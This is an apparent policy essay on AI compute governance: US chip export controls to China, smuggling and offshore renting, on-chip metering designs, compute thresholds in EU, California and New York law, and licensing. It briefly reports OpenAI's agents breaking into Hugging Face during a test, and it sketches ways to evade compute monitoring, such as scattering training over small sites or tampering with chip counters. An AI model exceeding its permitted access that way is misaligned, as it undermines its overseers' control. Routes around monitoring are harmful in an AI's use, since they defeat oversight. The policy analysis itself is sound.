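Chinese developers who lose access to the outputs of American models have to do more of the training themselves, which requires chips. Since October 2022 the United States has tried to keep the best chips from them, in the largest test so far of a hardware chokepoint. Chinese companies have much less computing power than American ones, but a large part of it came from smuggled chips or data centres abroad.

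### Four years of rules

The first rules required a licence to send China the most advanced AI chips or the machines for making them. Nvidia then designed the H800 for Chinese customers, a version of the H100 that stayed within the limits by exchanging data with other chips more slowly. The American government banned exports of the H800 to China in October 2023 and tightened the rules again in 2024.

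After that, policy both tightened and loosened. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing system for AI chips, but in May the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule. In December 2025 the Trump administration also began to consider sales of Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, having previously refused them all. Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War With China Is Failing* welcomed this as an admission that banning ordinary commercial chips does little for security and costs American industry a lot. But Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, estimates that mainland China had received only about 40,000 H200s by November 2026.

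Until 19 November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips in Malaysia that it could not legally import. The newest rule took effect that day. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply "significant" computing power to companies headquartered in China. Data centres that already do this have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need licences, unless the customer is an American company.

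"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance. A chip's total processing performance is its speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. A cluster that size would take about 14 years to do a training run of 10^26 FLOP, so the rule covers customers far smaller than the companies training frontier models.

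### The size of the gap

*How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, will make 1.5 million of them in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 6 million. Huawei's best chip is about half as fast as an H100, which Nvidia began shipping in 2022, and a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300. Huawei will produce roughly 1/25 as much total computing power as Nvidia. Even if all of Huawei's chips were its best model, the year's output would be about 750,000 H100-equivalents, less than half of what OpenAI alone was using at the end of 2025.

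China's chipmakers don't produce enough AI chips to meet demand at home. Shilov (2026, *Huawei shelves global AI chip rollout as China's own demand outstrips supply*) reports that Huawei has put off selling its AI chips abroad. The Chinese government has drafted a $295 billion plan for a national network of data centres in which 80% of the chips would be Chinese. James (2026, *China drafts $295 billion plan to build national AI data center grid*) warns that the country may not make enough chips to finish the network by 2028.

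Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power, people familiar with the matter told reporters (The Business Times). This is a second-hand forecast about a complete cutoff that hasn't happened, but Chinese developers rarely quantify how the controls affect them.

Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* estimates how much the gap in computing power between the United States and China depends on policy. In one scenario, the United States lets Chinese companies rent chips through American hyperscalers. In the other, it stops smuggling and unlicensed renting and withdraws the H200 licences. The table shows American computing power as a multiple of what Chinese companies can use, including rented chips.

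| American policy | 2027 | 2030, if Chinese chip production grows slowly | 2030, if it grows quickly |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Renting through American companies | 7 | 5 | 3 |
| Strict enforcement | 12 | 17 | 5 |

Rhodium Group says strict enforcement would double the US lead over China in computing power in 2027, from 6-fold to 12-fold. World AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If both countries grow at that rate, a 6-fold gap puts China about 18 months behind, and a 12-fold gap about 25 months. Strict enforcement would therefore add about seven months to China's delay in hardware. That is close to the extra six months Moonshot expects between releases, though the two figures measure different things.

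### Smuggled chips

Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. Epoch AI's ownership estimate puts China's share of the world total at 5%, but counting these chips would bring it closer to 10%.

The best-documented case concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that reportedly imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips between 2023 and November 2025 and rented many of them to Alibaba and other Chinese companies. When Nvidia audited Megaspeed in late 2025, it found about 86,000 chips but not the other 50,000. Nvidia later said it had visited more warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and Megaspeed denies smuggling. The Commerce Department nevertheless added Megaspeed to its list of restricted companies in November 2026.

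In another case, a Bangkok company reportedly received about $2.5 billion worth of AI servers. Grunewald points out that the servers would need more than 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, and Thailand has only a few hundred in total. In *Covert Compute*, Kondi (2026) used Chinese government records and Southeast Asian trade data to trace other restricted chips, including some that universities acquired.

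Trade statistics provide a rough check on the total. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. At Megaspeed's average price of about $34,000 a chip, the difference would buy roughly 90,000 chips.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) gives a far higher figure for all routes together, more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, or about 1.2 million chips if all were H100s. Part of the evidence is that China's reported server imports from Taiwan are 75 times Taiwan's reported server exports to China. Some mismatch is normal because China records where goods were made, while Taiwan records where it first sends them. The category also includes ordinary, unrestricted servers. But many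 of the servers cost $350,000 to $450,000 each, which suggests they contain AI chips. The rest of the estimate relies on private data that outsiders can't check.

The two estimates cover different routes and periods, so they don't have to agree. Even so, a government that can't tell whether its rival has smuggled 100,000 chips or a million would struggle to verify a limit on training.

### Rented chips

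Chinese companies got far more computing power by renting it abroad than from the reopened H200 sales. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the South China Morning Post, puts the rented total at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026. An H200 does arithmetic at the same speed as an H100, so that is about 25 times what the 40,000 H200s provide. The article's forecast of 2.8 million by the end of 2027 was published before the new rule.

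According to Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026), American officials began mapping these rentals in August 2026, after the release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 drew attention to them. Renting also makes other evidence harder to interpret. Outlook India's *Nvidia's Blackwell Chips Found In Chinese AI Models* (2026) reports that researchers found signs that Chinese developers had used Nvidia's restricted Blackwell chips. The developers could have used smuggled chips or rented chips abroad when that was still legal.

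Companies reacted to the November rule within weeks. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that Nvidia told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, that banks paused loans for data centres there, and that operators with Chinese tenants were trying to sell their chips. Governments can control the use of rented chips much more easily than that of smuggled ones. An operator can disconnect a customer and usually wants to keep buying from Nvidia, whereas nobody outside China can switch off a chip already in a Chinese data centre.

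The rule still leaves gaps. Nanos and colleagues note that a Chinese company may legally build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, though American officials could at least inspect those chips. The rule will face a tougher test in February, when existing data centres need licences and the government has to decide how many to grant.

### Do controls create their own competition?

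Critics say the controls gave China a reason to build what it used to buy. Tech Policy Press' *The China Chip Strategy That Is Backfiring on America* argues that the controls protected Huawei from foreign competitors and gave it eager customers, and Huawei executives have acknowledged that American policy helped. Federal Reserve researchers cited by Lawfare found that Chinese companies replaced American suppliers with others, including Chinese ones, and that the controls reduced the market value of American companies by more than $150 billion. Lawfare warns that this loss could reduce future American research.

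Huawei's recovery shows the risk of judging sanctions too early. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025) collects early commentary describing the company as "crippled" and "kneecapped" by American sanctions. Huawei is now the main alternative to Nvidia in China.

But Huawei is still far behind because its manufacturer, SMIC, can't pack transistors as densely as TSMC does. Money alone can't fix this, because the controls keep the best lithography machines out of China, and Somala and Bye don't expect Chinese-made replacements until after 2030. Meanwhile, Huawei plans to make its chips bigger, which raises costs and causes more defects, and to design them for less precise arithmetic. It also plans to join 8,192 chips into one system, whereas Nvidia's fastest links connect 72 in a rack. Distant chips in such a large system exchange data more slowly. Huawei hopes to start stacking layers of circuits in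 2030, but Nvidia will reportedly do so in 2028. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind throughout. The controls on chipmaking machines therefore seem to have worked better than the controls on chips.

Rhodium Group's scenarios suggest that the benefit of strict enforcement depends on whether it speeds up China's move towards self-reliance. If strict enforcement makes Chinese production grow quickly and a softer policy would keep growth slow, the gap in 2030 is fivefold under either policy, and strict enforcement only widens the lead in the years before. If Chinese production would grow at the same pace under either policy, strict enforcement also leaves a much larger gap in 2030. The second assumption seems closer to the truth, because China's government was spending heavily on chips before 2022 and continued when the US relaxed the rules. Still, higher demand for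 Huawei's chips must have helped the company somewhat.

### What nobody can know from this record

The effect of export controls is hard to measure because no one can observe how Chinese AI would have developed without them. Chinese AI companies have much less money than their American rivals, so they would have had fewer chips even without the controls. The chip shortage may have pushed DeepSeek to find its efficient methods, or DeepSeek may have found them anyway and done better with more chips. The US government also kept changing the controls and enforced them unevenly, which makes their effect harder to judge.

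Stockpiles delay the effect of export controls because companies can keep using chips they bought before a ban. DeepSeek trained its V3 and R1 models on H800s, according to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026). R1 came out in January 2025, 15 months after the United States banned sales of that chip to China. The model mostly showed the effect of the looser 2022 rules, which had allowed those sales, though some people took it as proof that the controls had failed.

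At the growth rate Emberson found, a stockpile of chips that made up 10% of the world's computing power would make up 3% a year later and less than 1% after two years. But the same chips can train better models each year as methods improve. Export controls are therefore better at preserving an American lead than at keeping China from any particular capability. And as *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) points out, the controls can't stop a Chinese lab from publishing the weights of a model it has already trained.

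### Training across many sites

Inspectors can look for frontier training because it normally needs a very large cluster. During training, chips constantly have to combine their results, and connections between buildings are much slower than those inside one. Researchers have found ways for each site to work alone for longer and send less data. If these methods became good enough, a developer could train a frontier model across many small sites that no inspector was watching.

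Publicly known training runs on widely scattered computers have been small. In 2024 the start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1, a model with 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens using computers across three continents. Training takes about six floating-point operations (FLOP) per parameter per token, so the run used roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, about 1,700 times less than a frontier run of 10^26 FLOP.

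Google trained its first Gemini Ultra model in 2023 across several data centres linked by its own fast connections. Splitting training this way makes it easier for a large company to find enough electricity, but each site is still large and easy to see. Training spread over three huge campuses is therefore only slightly harder to regulate, though spreading it over thousands of small sites would be a serious problem for a regulator.

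The November rule already covers some of this by counting data centres that work as a unit together. A run of 10^26 FLOP over three months would need almost 60 sites at the 760-chip limit, even if splitting the work caused no loss of efficiency. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett suggests further responses, such as limiting the memory of unmonitored clusters or asking internet providers to look for unusual data traffic. He concedes that a skilled adversary might get around the traffic checks, and that monitoring smaller clusters would make the system more intrusive.

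Reinforcement learning could make distributed training easier. Much of its compute goes into generating attempts at a task, which separate sites can do without exchanging much data. As developers use more reinforcement learning, they may have less need for one giant cluster, even if pre-training remains difficult to split up.

### Monitoring built into chips

Monitoring built into chips could help with both smuggling and scattered training, because it would work wherever the chips were, but it is one of the least developed options. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates 20 mechanisms by how ready they are, and those that governments could use today mostly need data centres to cooperate. Cloud companies already keep billing records of who used which chips and for how long. Software can also recognise AI training from power use and network traffic, with 95% accuracy in one set of tests.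 But nobody has systematically tested this software against people trying to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when they divide the work among several providers.

A meter on the chip would count the operations the chip performs and could stop the chip at a licensed limit. H100s already have such counters, but they were designed for finding faults and can be tampered with through the chip's built-in software.

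One proposed replacement would scatter 10,000 security circuits across the chip, each able to block essential functions unless it received a valid licence. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would use at most 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion transistors, but they would be physically exposed. Another design puts a guard processor in a sealed case, where it checks everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The case is easier to protect, but an attacker would have only one target to defeat, and engineers don't know how much the checks would slow the chip down.

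Neither design has a working prototype. According to an estimate cited in the same paper, leading chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop such a system, and another four years to get it into enough chips. If they started now, they would finish between 2032 and 2034.

By then, chips without meters would make up a tiny share of the world's computing power if recent growth continued. But those sold by the end of 2025 could still carry out more than 400 training runs of 10^26 FLOP at once, or fewer if some had worn out. China may also have its own advanced lithography machines by the early 2030s, and its chips would contain meters only if Beijing agreed.

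## What compute thresholds catch and miss

Developers report their own training compute, so compute thresholds don't depend on meters inside chips. The European Union, California and New York have all adopted such thresholds.

### The thresholds in law

The EU AI Act's *Article 51* presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. Under *Article 52*, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that it will. Unless the developer successfully argues that its model is an exception, it must test the model, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also classify a model below the threshold as posing a systemic risk. Training compute above a much lower threshold, 10^23 FLOP, usually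 indicates that a model counts as general-purpose at all, according to the CADE Project's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*.

The EU AI Office gained the power to enforce these rules on 2 August 2026. It sent developers its first formal requests for information three weeks later, as Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

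California's threshold is ten times higher, at 10^26. AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the text of the law, sets out two levels of duties. Every developer above the threshold must publish a basic report when it releases a model, and must tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. A developer with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, meaning risks of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident. It must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models it uses internally. The law took effect in January 2026, according to Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026).

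New York's RAISE Act uses the same two numbers but does not take effect until 1 January 2027. The law firm Davis Polk lists a few differences from California's law, including a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a requirement that large developers register and help pay for the office that supervises them. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with the other two.

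None of these laws requires developers to get permission before training a model. Neither did President Biden's executive order, which used the 10^26 threshold before President Trump revoked it. The order also had a second threshold, for data centres capable of more than 10^20 operations a second (Caputo, 2025, *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*). That is roughly 100,000 H100s at their rated 16-bit speed.

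### The case for a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the most careful defence of these rules. Heim and Koessler accept that compute is a crude guide to capability and an even cruder guide to risk. They want governments to use a threshold only to decide which models deserve a closer look. A developer whose model crosses it would notify the regulator and test the model, and the results would determine which safeguards it needs. A government could require some precautions before the tests are done, provided it dropped them if the results showed they were unnecessary.

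Compute is a useful basis for thresholds mainly because a developer can estimate it before training begins, while nobody can test a model's abilities or count its users until later. A cloud company can check the figure without learning how the model works. Large training runs are also expensive, so a high threshold spares universities and small companies. A developer that uses less compute to avoid the rules will usually get a weaker model, at least if it uses the same methods.

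The law article *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* gives a reason to test models after they cross a threshold. Early versions of GPT-3 could barely add or subtract, but arithmetic improved sharply at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP. Some researchers think such jumps are partly an illusion, because a test that gives no credit for nearly correct answers hides gradual improvement. Either way, a regulator can't predict which skills a model will have from the size of its training run alone.

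When a compute threshold serves as a first filter, false alarms are less serious than misses, because later tests will clear a harmless model but nobody has to test a dangerous one that stays below the threshold. The European Commission can partly remedy this by designating smaller models, but it has to notice them first. California has no such power. Lawmakers there narrowed the bill to exclude models below the compute threshold, according to a California Assembly analysis.

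### How rare is a run of 10^26 FLOP?

A threshold of 10^26 sounds as though it would apply to only a handful of companies. At its rated 16-bit speed, an H100 performs about 989 trillion operations a second. If it averages 40% of that speed for 90 days, it completes

989 × 10^12 × 0.4 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 3.1 × 10^21 operations

A run of 10^26 FLOP needs about 32,000 H100s for 90 days, or 0.2% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed, it would need about 43,000. OpenAI had enough compute for more than 50 such runs at once, and SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five leading developers, had enough for almost 20.

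Such a run isn't especially expensive for a large company either. At an illustrative rental price of $2 an hour per H100, it would cost about $140 million. A run at the EU's threshold would need only 3,200 H100s and cost $14 million. These figures leave out staff, data and failed experiments, which could cost far more than the final run.

So concentrated chip ownership doesn't by itself make runs of this size rare. They are rare as long as the owners use most of their chips for other things, such as serving customers and running experiments, or combine them for a few much larger runs. A company could train ten models with 10^26 FLOP each instead of one with 10^27, and the number of models above the threshold would rise without anyone buying another chip.

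### How many models will cross?

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many models will exceed various compute thresholds. They assumed that the compute used for AI would grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assigned 30 to 40% of it to training models for release, then divided that among large and small models in the proportions they found for 2017 to 2023. Since nobody knows how much of the total the largest training run will take, they ran the calculation 1,000 times with different values.

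| Threshold | End of 2025 | End of 2026 | End of 2028 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Above 10^25 FLOP, all models so far | 45 (32–64) | 77 (51–119) | 165 (103–306) |
| Above 10^26 FLOP, all models so far | 7 (3–11) | 24 (12–38) | 81 (45–148) |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest model, new that year | 14 (7–25) | 15 (6–29) | 15 (7–35) |

The table gives medians, with 90% ranges in brackets. The number of models above a fixed threshold grows faster every year, while the number close to the leader barely changes.

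The forecast has been reasonably accurate so far. It predicted 23 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2024, and Epoch AI had found 24. By mid-2025, Epoch AI had identified 33, along with 22 more that might have been above the threshold. At that pace, the total would have reached the low 40s by the end of the year, close to the forecast of 45. Only two models on the list, xAI's Grok-3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, were above 10^26 FLOP, and Epoch AI calls its estimate for Claude Opus 4 speculative.

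A list from mid-2025 can't confirm the figures for 2026. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projects about 30 models above 10^26 by the start of 2027. This is close to Kumar and Manning's 24, but both forecasts draw on the same database, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Epoch AI's scenarios range from 10 to 80 models.

Outsiders also have trouble telling which models are above the threshold. Epoch AI rates its compute estimates as precise for only nine of the 33 models. It inferred some of the others from benchmark scores, a method that was off by a factor of 2.2 on average when Epoch AI tested it on models with known compute. A model estimated at 1.5 × 10^25 could therefore easily be below the EU threshold. A regulator would need records from the developer or a cloud company to check.

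A regulator may struggle to examine so many models. The EU unit that evaluates them had 36 staff when its enforcement powers began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). If all 77 models in the median forecast were on sale in Europe, there would be about two for each employee. The actual ratio is probably lower, because the EU doesn't regulate models that developers offer only elsewhere, and many older models are no longer in use. Companies can also reuse much of their paperwork from one model to the next, and the 33 models on Epoch AI's list came from only about a dozen developers.

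### What training compute leaves out

Heim and Koessler advised governments to count only the compute used in pre-training. Post-training usually used about 1% as much compute as pre-training, and the highest figure they knew of was 14%, excluding a small robotics model. Measuring post-training compute would also be burdensome, because many companies fine-tune the same model repeatedly.

That advice was sensible in 2024, but reasoning models have made it out of date. Epoch AI, in an article written with members of Google DeepMind's policy newsletter, compares GPT-4o with o1, which OpenAI probably built from GPT-4o. Epoch AI's best guess is that the extra training took less than 10% as much compute as GPT-4o's pre-training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on a test of graduate-level science, and from 50% to 95% on hard mathematics problems. Part of the improvement came from letting o1 think for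 longer before it answered. Still, Epoch AI expects that using the same amount of compute for more pre-training would have made almost no difference.

Compute for reasoning training was growing about tenfold every three to five months when Epoch AI wrote, compared with four- to fivefold a year for pre-training. Growth that fast can't last once reasoning training takes up a large part of a developer's budget, but it can quickly change which models a threshold covers. If a developer uses 7 × 10^25 FLOP for pre-training and 4 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning, the model exceeds a 10^26 threshold only when both are counted. California and New York count both, and the EU's rules also count later training and the generation of synthetic data.

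Adding up compute from different kinds of training treats every operation as equally valuable, which is clearly wrong. A developer might get far more capability from the last tenth of its training compute than from the tenth before. Nobody knows how to weight the different kinds of training, and the right weights would probably change with each generation of models.

Some of the compute used to develop a model isn't counted in its total. Reinforcement learning often uses a separate reward model to grade the main model's attempts, and Epoch AI says existing rules ignore the compute used to build it. Generating synthetic data can also take a lot of compute. For Microsoft's phi-4, it took about a quarter as much as the model's whole pre-training budget. The EU counts compute used to generate synthetic data, but Biden's order did not.

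Distillation creates the biggest gap, because a student model's compute total leaves out the compute used to train its teacher. If the teacher took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and the student takes 5 × 10^24, the student is below both the EU and the California thresholds. A law could count the teacher's compute too, but then every cheap chatbot with a large teacher would count as a frontier model. A company that copied a rival's model also wouldn't know how much compute the rival had used. New York's original law covered distilled models whose compute cost more than $5 million, according to a summary on the legal site Mondaq. Davis Polk's account of the final version mentions only the 10^26 test.

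Compute thresholds can miss strong models such as DeepSeek's R1. Its estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP was less than half of the EU threshold and a twenty-fifth of California's. The Commission could have designated R1 anyway, and probably would have noticed it because it made world news within days, but a less famous model might get much less attention.

Finally, a training threshold doesn't reflect how people use the model, including how much they spend on inference and which tools they add. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, gives Claude access to files and other software, which makes Claude far more useful for programming without further training. A developer can test its model with the tools it sells, but not with every tool that customers will later build.

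Caputo worries that regulators have been relying not on the threshold but on knowing who the few leading companies are and looking at whatever they release. If reasoning training let many more developers reach the frontier, that informal knowledge would no longer be enough. But reasoning training also takes a lot of compute, so regulators probably haven't lost track of the leaders yet.

### Finding the leaders or stopping a danger

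People who debate whether a compute threshold should rise or fall often have different purposes in mind. If a government wants to watch whoever is building the most capable models, it has to raise the threshold as training runs get larger. But to watch every model that could help someone make a particular pathogen, it has to lower the threshold, because better methods let developers reach that ability with less compute each year.

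If methods improve by a factor of r each year, the compute needed for a fixed capability falls a hundredfold in

t = ln(100) ÷ ln(r) years

The table applies this to a capability that first took 10^26 FLOP.

| Improvement in methods | Time until 10^25 FLOP is enough | Time until 10^24 FLOP is enough |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3× a year | 2.1 years | 4.2 years |
| 20× a year | 9 months | 1.5 years |
| 60× a year | 7 months | 1.1 years |

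Most central estimates fall between the first two rows, and the third is a fast case within the error bars. A run of 10^24 FLOP needs only about 325 H100s for 90 days, which would cost about $1.4 million at the assumed rental price. By then, a threshold of 10^26 FLOP would not identify new developers with the capability.

The decline may be slower for a developer with only a few hundred chips, because some methods help large runs much more than small ones. But distillation gives small developers a shortcut.

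The two kinds of threshold can differ by a factor of almost 2,500 after three years. If the largest runs grow 4.5-fold a year, a threshold that starts at 10^26 and keeps up with them reaches about 9 × 10^27. One that starts at the same level but follows a fixed capability falls to about 4 × 10^24, even if the compute needed for that capability falls only 3-fold a year.

In Hyperdimensional's *Compute Thresholds are Ineffective* (2024), the policy writer Dean Ball argued that if governments keep raising the threshold, it will cover only the largest companies, which already test their models, while smaller ones soon reach the same capabilities unobserved. If governments leave it at 10^26, he argued, it will eventually cover much of the industry. He also thinks compute is a poor basis for a rule because companies already want to use less of it, whereas banks generally want to grow even though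 they face stricter rules as they do.

Ball's first objection is strong if a compute threshold is meant to stop a fixed danger, but much weaker if the threshold is meant to give early warning. The government would learn about a new capability from the first company to reach it, months or years before smaller developers reach it too. His point about incentives also applies less to the leading companies, which want to save compute but have mostly used the savings to train better models.

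California's law is mainly meant to identify the leading developers. The state's Department of Technology must recommend each year how to keep the law's definition at the frontier, and the legislature wanted to avoid burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. But the legislature also found that models behind the frontier may one day pose catastrophic risks, and that another law may then be needed. The purpose of the EU's threshold is less clear. The Commission must update it to account for better algorithms and hardware, so that it reflects "the state of the art". Better algorithms are a reason to lower a threshold that targets a fixed level of danger, but keeping up with the state of the art is a reason to raise one that targets the leading developers.

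Heim and Koessler list reasons to move the threshold in either direction. A government might lower it because algorithms have improved, more criminals are trying to misuse AI, or society has become more vulnerable. It might raise the threshold after learning that models of a certain size are harmless, or because supervising so many developers has become too expensive, or because defences have improved. For example, a model that can design a pathogen is less dangerous once laboratories screen every order for synthetic DNA.

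A falling threshold would soon cover too many models to manage. As of May 2025, Epoch AI had counted at least 324 models that were probably above 10^23 FLOP, only 156 of which met its standard for notable models. A threshold that started at 10^26 and fell by a factor of 20 a year would reach that level in a little over two years, by which time many more models would exceed it. A government can use a threshold to learn that a dangerous capability is coming, but it needs another way to deal with the capability once hundreds of developers have it.

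### A threshold that follows the leader

Regulators could avoid constant revisions by tying the threshold to the largest training run. In Kumar and Manning's example, a regulator notes the largest existing model at the start of each three-month period, and developers have extra duties for any new model that uses at least a tenth as much compute. This would cover around 15 new models a year by their median forecast, few enough for a fairly small office to examine properly.

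But the threshold would then depend on what the leading company does. If it trained a model ten times as large as any other, its rivals' models would fall below the threshold even though they were no less dangerous than before. A regulator could keep duties on models that were already covered, but new models of the same size would still be exempt. The leading company might also keep its largest training run secret, in which case the regulator would set the threshold too low and cover more models than it intended.

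A relative threshold, set at one-tenth of the largest model's training compute, would not have caught R1 either. The largest model on Epoch AI's list before R1's release was Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, at 5 × 10^25 FLOP, so R1 would have fallen just below the threshold. Grok-3 appeared a month later with 4.6 × 10^26 FLOP, which left R1 with less than a hundredth of the largest model's compute even though R1's abilities hadn't changed.

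### Testing capabilities directly

Capability tests measure something much closer to what governments care about than training compute does. A regulator could test whether a model can find security flaws or guide a novice through a dangerous experiment, however much compute went into it. SB 53 already combines the two approaches. Training compute determines which developers it covers, and the large ones must explain how they decide whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk.

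Capability tests can't be the first filter because they require a trained model. They also cost more than counting training operations, and a poor test can miss an ability that users later bring out with better tools. Requiring tests for every model would make many small companies pay to confirm that harmless models were harmless, while testing only large models would let small dangerous ones through. Cheap automatic tests for smaller models, followed by expensive expert tests for any that score unusually well, might be a reasonable compromise.

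Heim and Koessler also consider "effective compute", which adjusts a model's training compute for the quality of its methods. In principle this would account for better algorithms, but researchers' estimates of algorithmic progress differ so widely that a developer and a regulator could easily disagree by a factor of ten about a model's effective compute. The number of users is far easier to measure. It would identify models whose failure would affect many people, but not a dangerous model that a company uses only internally.

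### Regulating the company

Ball and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan have since proposed regulating companies instead of individual models, based on how much each company spends on AI research and development. A company above the threshold would have duties covering all its AI work, so the regulator wouldn't have to decide whether a reward model counts as part of another model's training, or whether two versions of a chatbot are one model or two.

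A rule for the whole company suits companies that use most of their research compute for experiments, as OpenAI did in 2024. It could also address dangers that arise before a release. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, the relevant questions were about the company's security and supervision, regardless of the model's FLOP count. A company-wide rule could cover those directly. It would also cover distilled models and heavy use of inference, as long as a large company was responsible for them.

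Research spending is hard to define. Google would have to separate frontier AI research from work on advertising and search, and some of its chips serve all three. A company could also describe experiments as product development, or let a partner pay for them. OpenAI's research compute probably cost about $8 billion in 2025, so these tactics wouldn't get it under a limit of, say, $1 billion, but they might help a company close to the limit.

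The California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which influenced SB 53, was doubtful about triggers based on general features of a developer, such as its headcount. A large company may do very little with AI, while a small, well-funded one may train some of the best models. That is a good objection to counting staff, but a trigger based on research spending largely avoids it, because a small company with an enormous research budget would still qualify.

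Under the revenue test that California and New York use, a start-up with billions of dollars from investors and no product to sell could train a model with 10^27 FLOP and avoid the stricter duties, although it would still have to meet the basic ones. New York originally defined a large developer as one that had spent more than $100 million on compute for training frontier models, which would have covered such a start-up. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* reports that the state replaced this test with California's revenue test.

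A limit on research spending could also miss efficient followers such as Z.AI, whose GLM-5.3 could produce working attacks on Firefox. A lower limit might cover Z.AI if it did business in the country that set the limit. No limit on research spending would cover a criminal who downloaded the finished model and paid only to run it.

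## Licensing developers, models and research

The laws in California, New York and the EU don't require licences. A government could require companies to get a licence to train a large model, to work on frontier AI at all, or to release a model or give foreigners access to it. It could also require a licence for anyone doing certain kinds of research. Each type of licence depends on a different kind of concentration.

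| What needs a licence | What has to be concentrated | Main way around it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A large training run | Big clusters of chips | Smaller, more efficient or scattered runs |
| A frontier developer | Organisations able to train such models | Moving to another country |
| The release of a model | Developers with equally good models | A rival's release |
| Foreign access to a model | Countries with equally good models | A foreign model |
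| Research | People and AI systems able to do it | Secret work on a few chips |

A licence for training can work even if thousands of people know how to train a model, as long as few of them have enough chips. A licence for release is harder to make effective. If five companies have equally good models and the regulator has power over only three, it can refuse all three and the other two can still release theirs. Research is the hardest to license because it needs the least equipment.

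### The case for asking first

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung and colleagues, 2023) makes the best-known academic case for licensing. It argues that ordinary product law may not be enough for frontier models because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers can't reliably prevent misuse after release, and capabilities spread quickly to other people. It proposes safety standards, a duty to register and report to the government, and a way to make companies comply. A regulator could fine companies that break the rules, but a fine comes after the harm. Requiring a licence to deploy a model widely, and perhaps to develop it, would let the regulator act beforehand, as regulators do with aircraft and medicines. Anderljung and colleagues would reserve licences for the riskiest activities.

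Some developers also want governments to have a veto. On 10 June 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory testing by qualified outsiders. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* lists the risks he wanted tested: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could accelerate the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block a model if the tests showed unacceptable risks.

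A licensing system keeps a model off the market until the government approves it. Amodei's proposal would let a company release its model after testing unless the government objected. The two would give the same result when the evidence is clear, but they differ when testers disagree about how dangerous a model is.

### Incumbents, capture and rivals abroad

Large companies can afford a licence more easily than small ones. If the paperwork and testing cost $20 million, that would be about 0.25% of the roughly $8 billion that OpenAI's research compute probably cost in 2025, but 14% of a newcomer's first $140 million training run. A high licensing threshold would exempt most small companies, but not the few that are trying to become large.

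Licensing delays may burden developers more than the paperwork does. The best open-weight models are about four months behind the best closed ones, so a four-month review could use up a company's lead over open-weight models. Whoever controls the review queue would have a great deal of power over the industry.

That power could corrupt the regulator in two ways. Companies might capture the regulator, since few people outside them know how to test frontier models. Several of the 2023 paper's co-authors worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Microsoft, so even the case for licensing relied partly on industry experts. Politicians might also use licences to reward friendly companies and punish others, which is why Amodei wanted protection against political favouritism. In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks any licensing system for weights should include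 free-speech protections, although it is unclear whether weights legally count as speech.

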